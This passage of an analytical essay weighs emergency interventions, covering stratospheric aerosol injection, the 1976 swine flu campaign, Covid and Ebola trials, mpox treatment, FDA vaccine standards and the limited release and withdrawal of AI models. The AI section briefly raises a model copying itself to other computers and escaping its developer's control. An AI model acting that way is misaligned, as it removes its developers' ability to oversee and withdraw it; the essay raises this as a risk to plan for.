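Suppose, for illustration, that agreement takes two years and that the government, once it has the aircraft, adds 0.1°C of cooling each year. Erbach estimates that building the aircraft would take about ten years. Reaching half a degree of cooling would then take another five. The government would need about 17 years' warning, or seven if the aircraft already existed. Pinatubo produced most of its cooling within about a year, so adding the cooling faster could save perhaps four years, but people would have less time to notice harm.

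These totals leave out testing, which by Reflective's estimates could take longer than building the aircraft.

Nobody can guarantee seven years' warning of an emergency, let alone 17. Scientists have found early signs of some tipping points, but Sillmann and colleagues explain that the methods used to detect them cannot give a precise date. The methods also work only when the climate changes more slowly than the system responds. Ice sheets and ocean currents respond so slowly that today's rapid warming may hide these signs.

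West Antarctica shows how long it can take to recognise an emergency. In 2015 Sillmann and colleagues cited evidence that warmer seas had pushed the ice sheet there past a tipping point during the previous 20 years, yet nobody had declared an emergency. Declaring one might have achieved little, because the ocean was driving the ice loss. Barrett and colleagues estimate that stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would take centuries to reverse a collapse.

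SAI would therefore work quickly only if its aircraft were ready. Without them, it would lose much of its speed advantage over emissions cuts, which would take at least a decade to stop global warming and would do so only once emissions were close to zero.

Markusson argues that a convincing warning may leave little time to act, because scientists need time to agree on a danger and governments need time to accept their findings. This makes it tempting to justify geoengineering pre-emptively, before anyone can show that the peril is near. International law's plea of necessity offers little support for doing so, because it requires a peril that is already clear.

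### The swine flu campaign of 1976

US health officials faced this choice in 1976. In February a 19-year-old soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratory tests identified a swine flu virus that scientists thought was related to the strain behind the 1918 pandemic. Thirteen soldiers, including the one who died, became severely ill, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected about 230.

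The virus had clearly spread from person to person, and most younger Americans had no immunity to it. But investigators found no outbreak beyond the base. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and needed months to make enough, so officials believed they could protect people by winter only if they decided in spring. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

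Vaccination began on 1 October, and about 45 million people, a fifth of the population, received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis or death. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 450 extra cases.

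This was a false alarm, but preparing for an epidemic was not necessarily a mistake. Suppose that the vaccine's side effects would kill 30 people, and that vaccinating early would save 10,000 more lives than waiting if the epidemic came. Early vaccination would then save lives on average if the chance of an epidemic were above about 0.3 per cent. Someone who put that chance at 2 per cent could reasonably have supported the campaign, even though they thought there was a 98 per cent chance that no epidemic would come.

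However, officials did not know the rate of side effects when they decided. A trial of 10,000 people would be expected to produce only 0.1 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, so it would probably not reveal the risk. The calculation also leaves out lost trust in vaccines, which could cost lives in a later epidemic.

The campaign's clearest weakness was that officials committed to using the vaccine when they only had to decide whether to make it. Between March and October, winter passed in the southern hemisphere without a swine flu epidemic. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and at first backed the plan, later argued for storing the doses until the disease appeared. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that influenza could spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. Both views were reasonable, but by October the government had new evidence that gave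 it good reason to reconsider.

A government worried about a tipping point could likewise build aircraft without deciding to use them. The comparison has limits, because aircraft would take much longer to develop than a vaccine, and their owners might become keen to fly them. Another difference is that doctors could stop vaccinating in a day. One false alarm also cannot show how often officials fail to act on a real emergency.

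### Whether a slow crisis can be an emergency

Corbett argues that a climate emergency does not have to be sudden, and separates *acute* climate emergencies, such as wildfires and heatwaves, from the *chronic* emergency of climate change as a whole. Critics compare climate change to diabetes, a serious condition that a patient manages for years. Corbett replies that wars and pandemics can also last for years, and that urgency depends on how much time people have compared with how much they need.

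Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid that will hit the Earth in ten years. If a defence would take ten years to build, the emergency has already begun. By the same reasoning, a slow collapse could be urgent if building the aircraft to respond to it took longer than the time remaining.

The asteroid example is a good answer to anyone who thinks an emergency must unfold in days, but climate change has no equivalent date of impact. Corbett accepts this, and agrees with Horton and Sillmann that tipping points alone cannot justify declaring an emergency. Corbett thinks governments would have to judge how much future warming they could withstand, and that scientists could not make that judgement for them.

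Corbett breaks the decision into three steps. Governments ask whether the risk is serious enough to need an urgent response, what response is necessary, and whether that response conflicts with normal law and politics. Countries agree that climate change is a serious risk, but they do not agree on the other two points. Corbett admits that it seems odd to demand extraordinary powers when "so much ordinary power goes unused".

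Corbett relies on widespread agreement that an emergency exists as one of the main protections against abuse. This requirement stops one frightened or ambitious leader from deciding alone, but Corbett acknowledges that it is circular to say an emergency exists when the authorities agree that it does. Legislatures can also agree that there is an emergency without meaning much by it. In 2019, Britain's Parliament, Canada's House of Commons and the European Parliament each declared a climate emergency, and lawmakers and observers have described such declarations as symbolic. A ban on SRM that lapsed whenever a parliament declared a climate emergency would have lapsed that year.

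Corbett would therefore have different bodies recognise an emergency, authorise a response, carry it out and monitor it. Rome's dictators worked under limits of this kind for nearly 300 years. But their emergencies were mostly invasions and revolts, which tended to end by winter, when the dictator could step down. SRM might have to continue for decades, and Corbett concedes that this fits badly with the idea that emergencies should end.

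The dispute with Horton is mainly about the effect of the word "emergency", which Horton thinks will make governments reckless and Corbett expects to put people on their guard. Markusson reports that arguments for geoengineering often have an unstated "emergency logic" in the background. If that is right, avoiding the word would not remove the reasoning, and a rule would have to address it openly.

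### Who gains from a declaration

Sillmann and colleagues write that people can only "declare" an emergency, never "discover" one. This goes too far if it means that the facts don't matter, since an ice sheet loses mass whatever anyone calls it. But people must still decide how much loss is intolerable, and their interests affect the answer. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, describes the damage to human societies so far as marginal, and objects that the idea of a "break in case of emergency" technology assumes a clear threshold that everyone can see.

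Most studies assume that a government would use SAI because climate change was hurting its people. Young (2023), in *Considering stratospheric aerosol injections beyond an environmental frame*, argues that security and politics could matter just as much. Climate change is an awkward problem for security officials because it has no enemy to fight and no single remedy, and SAI would give them a specific action to take. Young warns that a government might declare an emergency because it had the technology, whether or not the climate had reached any scientific threshold.

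A deadly heatwave or flood would add to the pressure, because voters might demand action and leaders could use SAI to show that they were responding. Sillmann and colleagues add that it would be hard to prove whether SAI had worked, because scientists struggle to separate human influence from natural variation in many kinds of extreme weather. Leaders could therefore claim credit for a mild year while attributing a bad one to natural variation.

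Researchers often name India and China as countries that might act alone. Young thinks the United States is a stronger candidate, even though climate change has hurt it less than it has hurt many other countries. The United States has the military strength to protect a programme and resist sanctions, and its economy and armed forces depend heavily on fossil fuels, so it would gain from delaying a costly transition away from them. Young also points to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified as a way to remove a future threat. India has more to fear from SAI, which could disrupt its monsoon, and China has shown more interest in removing carbon dioxide.

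Young's argument shows that such a motive is plausible, but it relies heavily on how the United States has behaved in other fields and is not evidence of a plan. A government can also gain from denying a real emergency, for example to avoid paying for a response. Self-interest is therefore a reason to have someone else check a government's claim, whether it declares an emergency or denies one.

Outsiders can make part of that check without knowing what a leader is thinking, by asking which danger the government says it is responding to and whether the proposed measure could reduce it in time. If a government announced that it would start SAI to reverse the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, other countries could reject the justification on the existing evidence, even if they agreed that the collapse was real.

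## Whether an intervention can be tested while in use and withdrawn if it fails

A government that mistakes a false alarm for an emergency does less damage if it soon learns that its measure isn't working and can stop using it. In the earlier example, early withdrawal halved the confidence the government needed before acting, from 75 per cent to 37.5 per cent. But the ability to stop is of little use unless the government can tell from using the measure that it has failed.

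### Testing drugs during the Covid-19 pandemic

British doctors began enrolling Covid-19 patients in a trial called RECOVERY on 19 March 2020, before anyone had shown that a drug could reduce deaths from the disease. Researchers at 176 hospitals randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several drugs, including hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. By 8 June the trial had 11,303 patients, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*.

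RECOVERY was an *adaptive* trial, meaning its organisers could add or drop treatments as evidence came in. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* explains that an independent committee assessed the interim results, which would become public if they gave strong evidence about deaths.

The organisers announced the hydroxychloroquine result in early June and the dexamethasone result on 16 June, less than three months after the first patient enrolled. The death rates below come from *Current COVID-19 treatments* for hydroxychloroquine, and from *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* and *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* for dexamethasone:

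| Drug and patients | Died within 28 days, with the drug | Died within 28 days, usual care alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Dexamethasone, patients on ventilators | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Dexamethasone, patients not needing oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every 36 patients treated, and one for every eight on ventilators. It did not help patients who could breathe without extra oxygen. Patients given hydroxychloroquine had a higher death rate, which chance could explain, but the result made a large benefit very unlikely. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* later pooled 13 trials with 18,540 patients and found no benefit, but about 24 per cent more serious adverse events.

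*Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* points out that RECOVERY had no placebo and that doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug. These weaknesses matter less when researchers are counting deaths than when they are asking patients how they feel. Six other randomised trials of steroids found no difference in deaths, but smaller trials could easily miss an effect the size of dexamethasone's overall benefit. With 100 patients in each group, chance alone would typically shift the difference in death rates by about six percentage points, twice that benefit.

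### What the American authorisation could not show

On 28 March 2020 the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation that let doctors give hydroxychloroquine from the national stockpile to hospital patients who were unable to join a trial. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, ten days after RECOVERY's organisers announced that the drug did not reduce deaths. Its reasons included a large randomised trial that had found no benefit.

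The FDA could easily withdraw the authorisation, and did so after 11 weeks. But American doctors could not tell from treating patients under it how those patients would have fared without the drug. Much of the evidence for stopping came from a trial in another country.

RECOVERY's figures show how unrandomised use could have made dexamethasone look harmful even while it was saving lives. Suppose doctors had given it mainly to the sickest patients, so that 80 per cent of those who got it were on ventilators and 20 per cent didn't need oxygen, with those proportions reversed among patients who did not get it. At the death rates in the table, 27 per cent of the treated patients would have died, against 19.5 per cent of the others.

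Researchers could correct for that difference because hospitals record who is on a ventilator, but they can't correct for something nobody recorded, such as a doctor's hunch that a patient will survive. Random assignment balances both recorded and unrecorded differences between the groups, apart from chance differences, which tend to be smaller in larger trials.

### The Ebola ring vaccination trial

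A trial can vary when people get a treatment instead of permanently denying it to some of them. Researchers tested an Ebola vaccine this way in Guinea in 2015. Whenever a laboratory confirmed a new case, a team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, a group they called a ring. The researchers then randomly assigned each ring to be vaccinated immediately or 21 days later. They had considered using a placebo, but *The ring vaccination trial* reports that this was unacceptable in Guinea because it would leave vulnerable people unprotected when a promising vaccine was available.

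The design also solved a statistical problem. Only about 0.13 per cent of people in the three worst-affected countries caught Ebola, so most volunteers in an ordinary trial would never have been exposed to the virus. By focusing on people around new cases, the researchers reached those most likely to catch it.

In *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*, Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017) counted only cases that began at least ten days after a ring's assignment. People who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could protect them. None of the 2,119 people vaccinated immediately became a counted case, compared with 16 of the 3,096 eligible people in the delayed rings. The estimated efficacy was 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 68.9 to 100.

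The comparison may slightly overstate the vaccine's effect because the immediate group contains only people who accepted vaccination, while the delayed group also includes people who refused it and may have taken greater risks.

On 31 July 2015 an independent safety board recommended ending the delays, although the interim results had not met the statistical test the researchers had set for stopping early. The board had good reasons to relax this written standard, because the epidemic was fading and few new rings were likely to appear. After that, everyone eligible in a new ring could have the vaccine at once. *Ring vaccination with rVSV-ZEBOV under expanded access in response to an outbreak* describes how health workers used the vaccine again when Ebola returned to Guinea in March 2016.

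### Tecovirimat for mpox

During the international mpox outbreak of 2022, many doctors prescribed the antiviral tecovirimat before any randomised trial in mpox patients had produced results. The FDA had approved the drug in 2018 for smallpox, which is caused by a related virus, based on animal studies and safety data from 359 healthy adults, according to *From neglected to notoriety*. In the United States, doctors could give it to mpox patients under an expanded-access programme, which allows treatment with a drug that the FDA has not approved for that use.

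Several studies reported that most mpox patients recovered after a 14-day course of tecovirimat. But *Monkeypox Virus*, a review of the disease and its treatment, notes that most of these studies had no control group. Mpox usually clears up without treatment within a few weeks, so most of these patients would probably have recovered anyway.

Tecovirimat did not heal skin lesions faster than a placebo in any of the four placebo-controlled trials reported so far, and *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* describes their results as uniformly negative. The two largest trials had 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 480 in Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland. The drug might still help some patients, because *Mpox 2022 to 2025 Update* points out that most participants in one of the trials started treatment more than five days after falling ill.

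The drug was safe, so the direct harm was small. The main harm was the delay in getting evidence, because the first large trial had no results until 2024. American health officials could have offered the drug to everyone at high risk of severe disease and randomly assigned it among the rest. A lottery is also a fair way to allocate scarce doses, and the people who lose it form a comparison group.

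### Detecting the effects of stratospheric aerosol injection

Researchers testing stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would have no untreated planet to use as a control, so they would have to compare the climate during a programme with the climate before it, or with a model's estimate of the climate without it.

Sellitto (2026) estimates that a proposed satellite instrument could detect even weak injections of sulphur dioxide within hours to a few days. The extra sunlight reflected by the particles would be harder to measure. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) puts it at between 0.1 and 1 watt per square metre, against a constantly varying natural background of 100 to 250. Satellites that measure this radiation would probably miss an increase of less than about 0.7 watts per square metre.

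The effects on climate would take longest to detect because global temperature varies from year to year with El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and other natural changes. Temperature and rainfall in a single country vary much more.

MacMartin, Irvine and colleagues (2019), in *Technical characteristics of a solar geoengineering deployment and implications for governance*, looked at a simulation in which SAI holds temperatures steady while greenhouse gas emissions continue to rise. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, trained a statistical model to recognise which of five strategies had produced a simulated climate. They also report an earlier result by Dong and colleagues for seven programmes that each release particles at one latitude without coordination. *Climate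 Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) considers a field test that varies a cooling of 0.1°C on a six-year cycle. Their estimates are:

| What scientists want to detect | Years needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A change in the trend of global temperature or rainfall | About 10 | MacMartin and colleagues |
| A change in the trend of South Asian temperature | About 20 | MacMartin and colleagues |
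| A change in the trend of South Asian rainfall | More than 80 | MacMartin and colleagues |
| Which of five coordinated strategies is in use | 8 to 14 | Petchetti and Visioni |
| Which of seven uncoordinated programmes is in use | About 2 | Dong and colleagues |
| A cooling of 0.1°C that rises and falls every six years | 25 | *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* |

A lopsided programme would be quick to identify because it would change regional climates so much. A careful programme would change them less, which would make it safer but also harder to evaluate.

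These estimates come from computer simulations, in some cases very few. Petchetti and Visioni used one climate model and three simulations of each strategy. In its best year, their best classifier identified which of the five strategies was being used 87 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It needed data on rainfall and sea ice as well as temperature, because all five strategies aimed for the same global temperature.

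MacMartin and colleagues point out that if an effect of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is hard to detect, it is small compared with natural variation and so may not do serious harm. That is more reassuring about average rainfall than about rare disasters. If SAI turned a once-in-a-century drought into a once-in-50-years drought, droughts that severe would be twice as frequent, but the records might not show the change for generations.

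Monitoring more climate measures produces more false positives. If scientists track 200 regional measures and test each at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, about ten will appear to have changed even if stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) has affected none of them. Scientists can check whether climate models predict each change, but they are monitoring the climate partly because the models may be wrong.

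### Judging SAI by local weather

Voters and leaders might judge an intervention before the statistics can show whether it works. *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment* (Keys, Barnes and colleagues, 2022) examines ten simulations of a programme that begins in 2035 and holds global warming at 1.5°C. The simulations differ only in natural variation. In the programme's first decade, between 10 and 55 per cent of the world's population lived in places that kept getting warmer, depending on the simulation.

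Beijing, for example, warmed in some simulations and stayed level or cooled in others. Many parts of the world had at least one year in that first decade that was hotter than any in the 20 years before the programme began. Keys and colleagues found that large countries with large economies were especially likely to have many people living in places that warmed.

A government could therefore abandon a programme that was working or expand it unnecessarily. To avoid these mistakes, governments would need to agree, before the programme starts, which measurements count and how long to wait before judging them.

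### What a slow start would reveal

MacMartin and colleagues give two reasons for increasing stratospheric aerosol injection gradually. Surprises would appear while the programme was still small, and sudden cooling could temporarily weaken monsoon rains because land cools faster than the ocean. But a small programme has small effects, which take longer to detect.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let *r* be the cooling added each year, *t* the number of years since the start, and *σ* the typical size of natural year-to-year swings in temperature. The average cooling over the first *t* years is *rt*/2. If scientists compare those years with the *t* years before, the typical error from chance is *σ*√(2/*t*). For the cooling to be at least twice that error, they must wait until

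*rt*/2 ≥ 2*σ*√(2/*t*).

Suppose *σ* is 0.1°C for the whole planet and 0.5°C for one region, and that the region cools as fast as the planet does:

| Where scientists look | Cooling added each year | Years to detect it | Total cooling by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole planet | 0.02°C | 9 | 0.19°C |
| Whole planet | 0.1°C | 3 | 0.32°C |
| One region | 0.02°C | 27 | 0.54°C |
| One region | 0.1°C | 9 | 0.93°C |

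Starting slowly delays the test result, but the programme is smaller by the time the result is known. The actual wait would probably be longer, because warm years tend to cluster and scientists don't know exactly how much warming greenhouse gases would have caused.

The programme's operators would not always have to wait for a statistically clear answer before adjusting the amount of sulphur. They could adjust it every year because they know that more particles mean more cooling. This would not work for rainfall in a particular country if scientists did not know whether SAI was increasing or reducing it.

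Scientists could learn about the particles much sooner, even before deployment. In *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection*, Nemet (2026) found that plans for early deployment involve about ten million times as much material as the largest proposed experiments.

The larger of Reflective's two proposed outdoor tests would fall in that gap. *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment* describes one or two converted airliners releasing about 25,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide over one season, roughly 250 tonnes a day. Satellites could follow the particles for months. The release would not noticeably change the climate, since the Ruang volcano in Indonesia released about 12 times as much in 2024 without measurably affecting it.

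The test therefore couldn't directly show how regional temperature or rainfall would respond. Reflective acknowledges that the aircraft and ground facilities would be close to those needed for deployment, so deciding to run the test would suggest that deployment was already under serious consideration. Nemet proposes "exit ramps", conditions fixed in advance under which testing must stop.

### How quickly SAI could be stopped

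Parker and Irvine (2018) explain in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that termination shock happens only if the programme is masking a lot of warming, stops suddenly, and stays off.

One suggested threshold is roughly 0.4°C of cooling. About half of the eventual warming arrives within ten years of a sudden stop, so suddenly ending a programme of that size would add about 0.2°C in a decade. That is close to the fastest rate of warming in an optimistic emissions scenario, and it would add to any warming from new emissions. For a much larger programme, *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) cites a 2007 estimate that temperatures could rise up to 20 times as fast as they were rising at the time.

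A gradual phase-out would avoid the shock. To keep the added warming to 0.2°C a decade, governments would need 50 years to phase out each degree of cooling. In the example of one region and a slow start, scientists detected the effect after 27 years, when the programme was masking 0.54°C of warming. If they found then that SAI was doing serious harm, phasing it out at this rate would take another 27 years. Governments could stop faster, but they would have to weigh the harm from SAI against the harm from rapid warming.

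The need to withdraw slowly is a problem for proposals that promise easy withdrawal. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026) sets out requirements for engineered particles, including a controlled phase-down over "a years-to-decade time scale". At Parker and Irvine's rate, ten years is long enough to phase out only a programme that cools the planet by 0.2°C or less. Another requirement is that the particles disappear quickly after releases stop. That would help if the particles were harmful, but would leave less time to restart a programme that had stopped by accident.

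Governments could phase out stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) without bringing the warming back if they removed enough carbon dioxide from the air. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model, treats the warming that SAI masks as a debt, and termination shock, the rapid warming after a sudden stop, as a default on it. In the model, SAI tends to reduce research into carbon removal by lowering the price that polluters pay for emissions. The risk of a sudden stop partly restores the incentive to do this research, because removing carbon reduces the debt. SAI could therefore slow the research that would allow a safe phase-out.

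### How likely termination shock is

Parker and Irvine think people have exaggerated the risk, because an interruption would not cause an immediate shock. About 92 per cent of the particles would remain after a month, and more than half would remain after eight months. The oceans would also delay the warming. Operators who resumed within a few months could prevent most of the warming.

They also think a programme would be easy to protect. They assume a very large one would cost about $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run, which several countries could afford. If aircraft flew from bases around the world and some countries kept spare fleets, a terrorist attack or regional war could not easily end the programme.

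Catriona McKinnon, a political philosopher at the University of Exeter, considers this far too optimistic. In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, she argues that it would require countries and private companies to trust one another for decades, possibly centuries. A country with a spare fleet would also have a reason to sabotage the main one, because it could then control the world's temperature. And countries don't always do what they can afford, as their record on cutting emissions shows.

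The comparison with emissions cuts is weaker than it looks. A country that cuts emissions bears the burden now for benefits that come later and go mostly to others. A country facing termination shock would itself suffer badly within a few years, so most governments that could restart SAI would have a strong reason to do so. McKinnon's argument about sabotage is stronger, because it applies to countries that are rationally pursuing their own interests.

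A global catastrophe could also stop a stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) programme. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021) calls this a *latent risk* because it does no harm until something else triggers it. After a nuclear war, for example, survivors might be unable to maintain SAI and then face rapid warming as well. The paper describes the risk from a small, well-coordinated programme as negligible, but calls it doubtful that governments would coordinate so well for decades.

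Another drawback of Parker and Irvine's safeguards is that they would make SAI difficult to withdraw if it failed. Parker and Irvine write that if many countries can maintain SAI, no single country can end it. This protects the world against an accidental stop, but a country harmed by SAI could not stop it without persuading all the others.

### Project Glasswing as a limited release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered a leap in hacking ability. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. This limited use was urgent because the work would be most valuable before attackers had equally capable models.

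In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them. This matters because defenders most need to find and fix flaws, while exploiting them is mainly useful to attackers.

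Defenders also need people to make the repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck of the flaws on Anthropic's public list of AI discoveries. VulnCheck found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent.

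The count shows that flaws were found much faster than they were fixed. It doesn't show whether Glasswing made software safer overall, because nobody knows how many of these flaws attackers would have found, or maintainers would have fixed, without it. Even a few repairs could be valuable if they fixed the most dangerous flaws.

Anthropic could have learned more by using the Ebola trial's design. For example, it could have chosen 200 similar software projects, given a random half access immediately and the rest two months later, and compared how many serious flaws each group fixed during those two months. The delay would have left some projects exposed for longer, but Anthropic was already choosing who got access first.

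A limited release tests a model's benefits better than its dangers. Selected organisations have little reason to attack anyone with the model, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals would do with it. Rare disasters are also difficult to rule out. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without a disaster, the disaster rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 1,000 safe tasks, the risk could still be about 3 in 1,000 per task, which would be intolerable if the disaster were bad enough.

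### Withdrawing an AI model

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on how the developer released it. A *hosted* model runs on computers the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, block certain requests, cut off a customer or shut down the model for everyone within hours. It can also withdraw only the dangerous part of a service. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

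Other developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the model, copy it, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. If the developer later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, it can delete its own copy and ask others to do the same, but it can't make them comply or find out who has a copy.

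Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers evaluate it in ways that a hosted service rarely allows, and publish what they find without the developer's permission. But their findings come too late for the developer to act on them. A developer could get much of the same benefit by giving outside testers full access to the weights on its own computers before deciding whether to publish them.

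Even a hosted model can't always be withdrawn completely. Thieves might have stolen the weights, or the model might have copied itself to other computers. Shutting it down would not erase what users had already learned from it, including how to exploit unfixed flaws. Customers might also depend on the model. If a hospital had replaced its night staff with an AI system, suddenly switching the system off could endanger patients, a small-scale version of termination shock. The hospital could reduce that danger by keeping enough trained staff to take over.

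### Interventions that meet both conditions

Many drugs and vaccines can be tested while in use and withdrawn if they fail. Their main effects appear within weeks, doctors can test them in large randomized trials, and a health authority can stop using them without leaving patients worse off than if it had never started. Vaccines are harder to withdraw fully, because stopping a vaccination campaign doesn't remove the vaccine from people who have already had it. Trials can still miss harms that are very rare or take years to appear.

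Some local methods of reflecting sunlight could also be tested while in use and withdrawn if they fail. The sea salt used to brighten clouds stays in the air for only days, so researchers could spray on randomly chosen days, compare those days with the rest, and stop at any time. They would learn about local cooling, but not about the effects of brightening clouds around the world.

A hosted AI model can meet both conditions when it does a specific job with measurable results, such as finding software flaws, and its users can manage without it. It doesn't meet them if the main danger is a rare catastrophe or the model's escape from its developer's control. A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

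Global stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) cannot be both adequately tested while in use and safely withdrawn if it fails. A programme small enough to stop suddenly without much harm could show how the particles behave and, after some years, whether the planet was cooling, but it would probably be too small to show how SAI affects the rainfall that billions of people depend on.

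## Whether standards have held in medicine and climate research

When people can't safely withdraw a measure that fails, their protection has to come mostly from the standard it must meet before use. The clearest recent test of such a standard came in 2020, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required Covid-19 vaccines to meet a published threshold, against the president's wishes. That year the FDA also authorised a Covid treatment on weak evidence, and Russia approved a vaccine before its main trial. Climate research has had a few smaller tests.

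### The American standard for Covid-19 vaccines

The FDA published its efficacy standard for Covid-19 vaccines on 30 June 2020, about four weeks before the first large American trials began. To be licensed, a vaccine should prevent at least 50 per cent of cases in a placebo-controlled trial, and the lower end of the confidence interval around that estimate should be above 30 per cent.

The second number makes it less likely that a vaccine passes because of lucky early results. Suppose a trial with two equal groups records 20 cases among vaccinated people and 40 among those given a placebo. The estimated efficacy is 1 − 20/40, or 50 per cent. But with only 60 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 71 per cent, so the vaccine fails. At the same ratio, it would need about 153 cases to pass. A more effective vaccine can pass with fewer. If the 60 cases were split 10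 to 50, the estimate would be 80 per cent and the lower limit about 61 per cent.

This bar applied to a full licence, and officials could legally have authorised a vaccine for emergency use on much less evidence. On 6 October the FDA closed most of that gap. It applied the same efficacy bar to emergency authorisations and required at least two months of observation after the last dose for at least half the participants in the main trial. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry backs clear FDA standards for COVID vaccine authorization* (2020) reports that the FDA also wanted safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people.

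Two months of follow-up covered the six weeks or so in which harmful reactions to vaccines usually appear, and gave researchers some time to see whether early protection faded. Krause and Gruber, then senior officials in the FDA's vaccine office, wrote in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020) that confidence in an authorised vaccine would depend on how rigorous the criteria were, including the length of follow-up.

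The FDA took an emergency shortcut of its own in writing this standard. Its *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) says the agency skipped public comment because it was not feasible. The document also labels its contents "nonbinding recommendations", so the FDA could legally have departed from them. The October requirement came during the political fight, but the companies did not yet know their trial results, so nobody could choose a pass mark to suit a particular vaccine.

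### The fight before the election

President Donald Trump had often said that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. In September, newspapers reported that the FDA was considering two months of follow-up, which would make that date almost impossible to meet. Trump called the plan political and said the White House might not approve it. Pharmaceutical Executive reports that the administration's opposition delayed the guidance by several weeks.

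On 8 September the heads of nine vaccine developers, including Pfizer, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, had already pledged to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a large trial designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. The pledge made it harder for the White House to bypass the FDA. A government agency, not a manufacturer, had asked the FDA to authorise hydroxychloroquine, but officials would have struggled to authorise a new vaccine whose maker said the evidence wasn't ready.

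The companies were also protecting themselves. American law shielded them from most lawsuits over Covid vaccines, but a loss of public trust could still have spread to their other products. The joint pledge made a company that waited for its trial results less likely to lose the market to a rival that did not wait.

The FDA then published its advice to companies on 6 October by including it in briefing papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers. It issued the formal guidance hours later, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). That night Trump called the rules "just another political hit job" in a tweet quoted by Roll Call.

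When the advisers met on 22 October, several thought the FDA had asked for too little. RAPS reported that Sheldon Toubman, the committee's consumer representative, asked whether two months was "a little short" and pointed out that the World Health Organization recommended three. In a later summary, FDA (2020) recorded broad agreement among the advisers that the evidence should not fall below the October standard. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccines* interpreted the advisers' doubts as support for the FDA in its dispute with the White House. After the meeting, anyone who wanted to lower the standard would have had to publicly overrule both the FDA's staff and its outside advisers.

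### The authorisations, and what the wait cost

Pfizer had planned to take its first look at the results after 32 cases, but after talks with the FDA it decided to wait for at least 62. By the time it looked there were 94. On 9 November it announced that the vaccine was more than 90 per cent effective. It applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had two months of safety data.

The final count was 8 cases among vaccinated people and 162 in a placebo group of about the same size, an efficacy of 95 per cent. On 10 December the outside advisers voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day, and Moderna's, which was 94 per cent effective, a week later. Newspapers reported that on the day of the first authorisation the White House chief of staff had told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to finish by evening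 or resign. Hahn disputed this account. By then the vaccine had already met the agency's standard, so the threat could affect only how quickly the paperwork was finished.

The follow-up rule delayed Pfizer's application by at most 11 days after the first efficacy result. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 in December, but most of them could not have had a vaccine yet, because Americans received only about 3 million doses by the end of the year. If those doses went to 3 million people who each had a 1 in 50,000 chance per day of dying from Covid-19, fully protecting all of them 11 days sooner would have saved about 660 lives. Those deaths matter, but they are few compared with the lives at stake if millions of people had avoided vaccination because they saw the authorisation as political.

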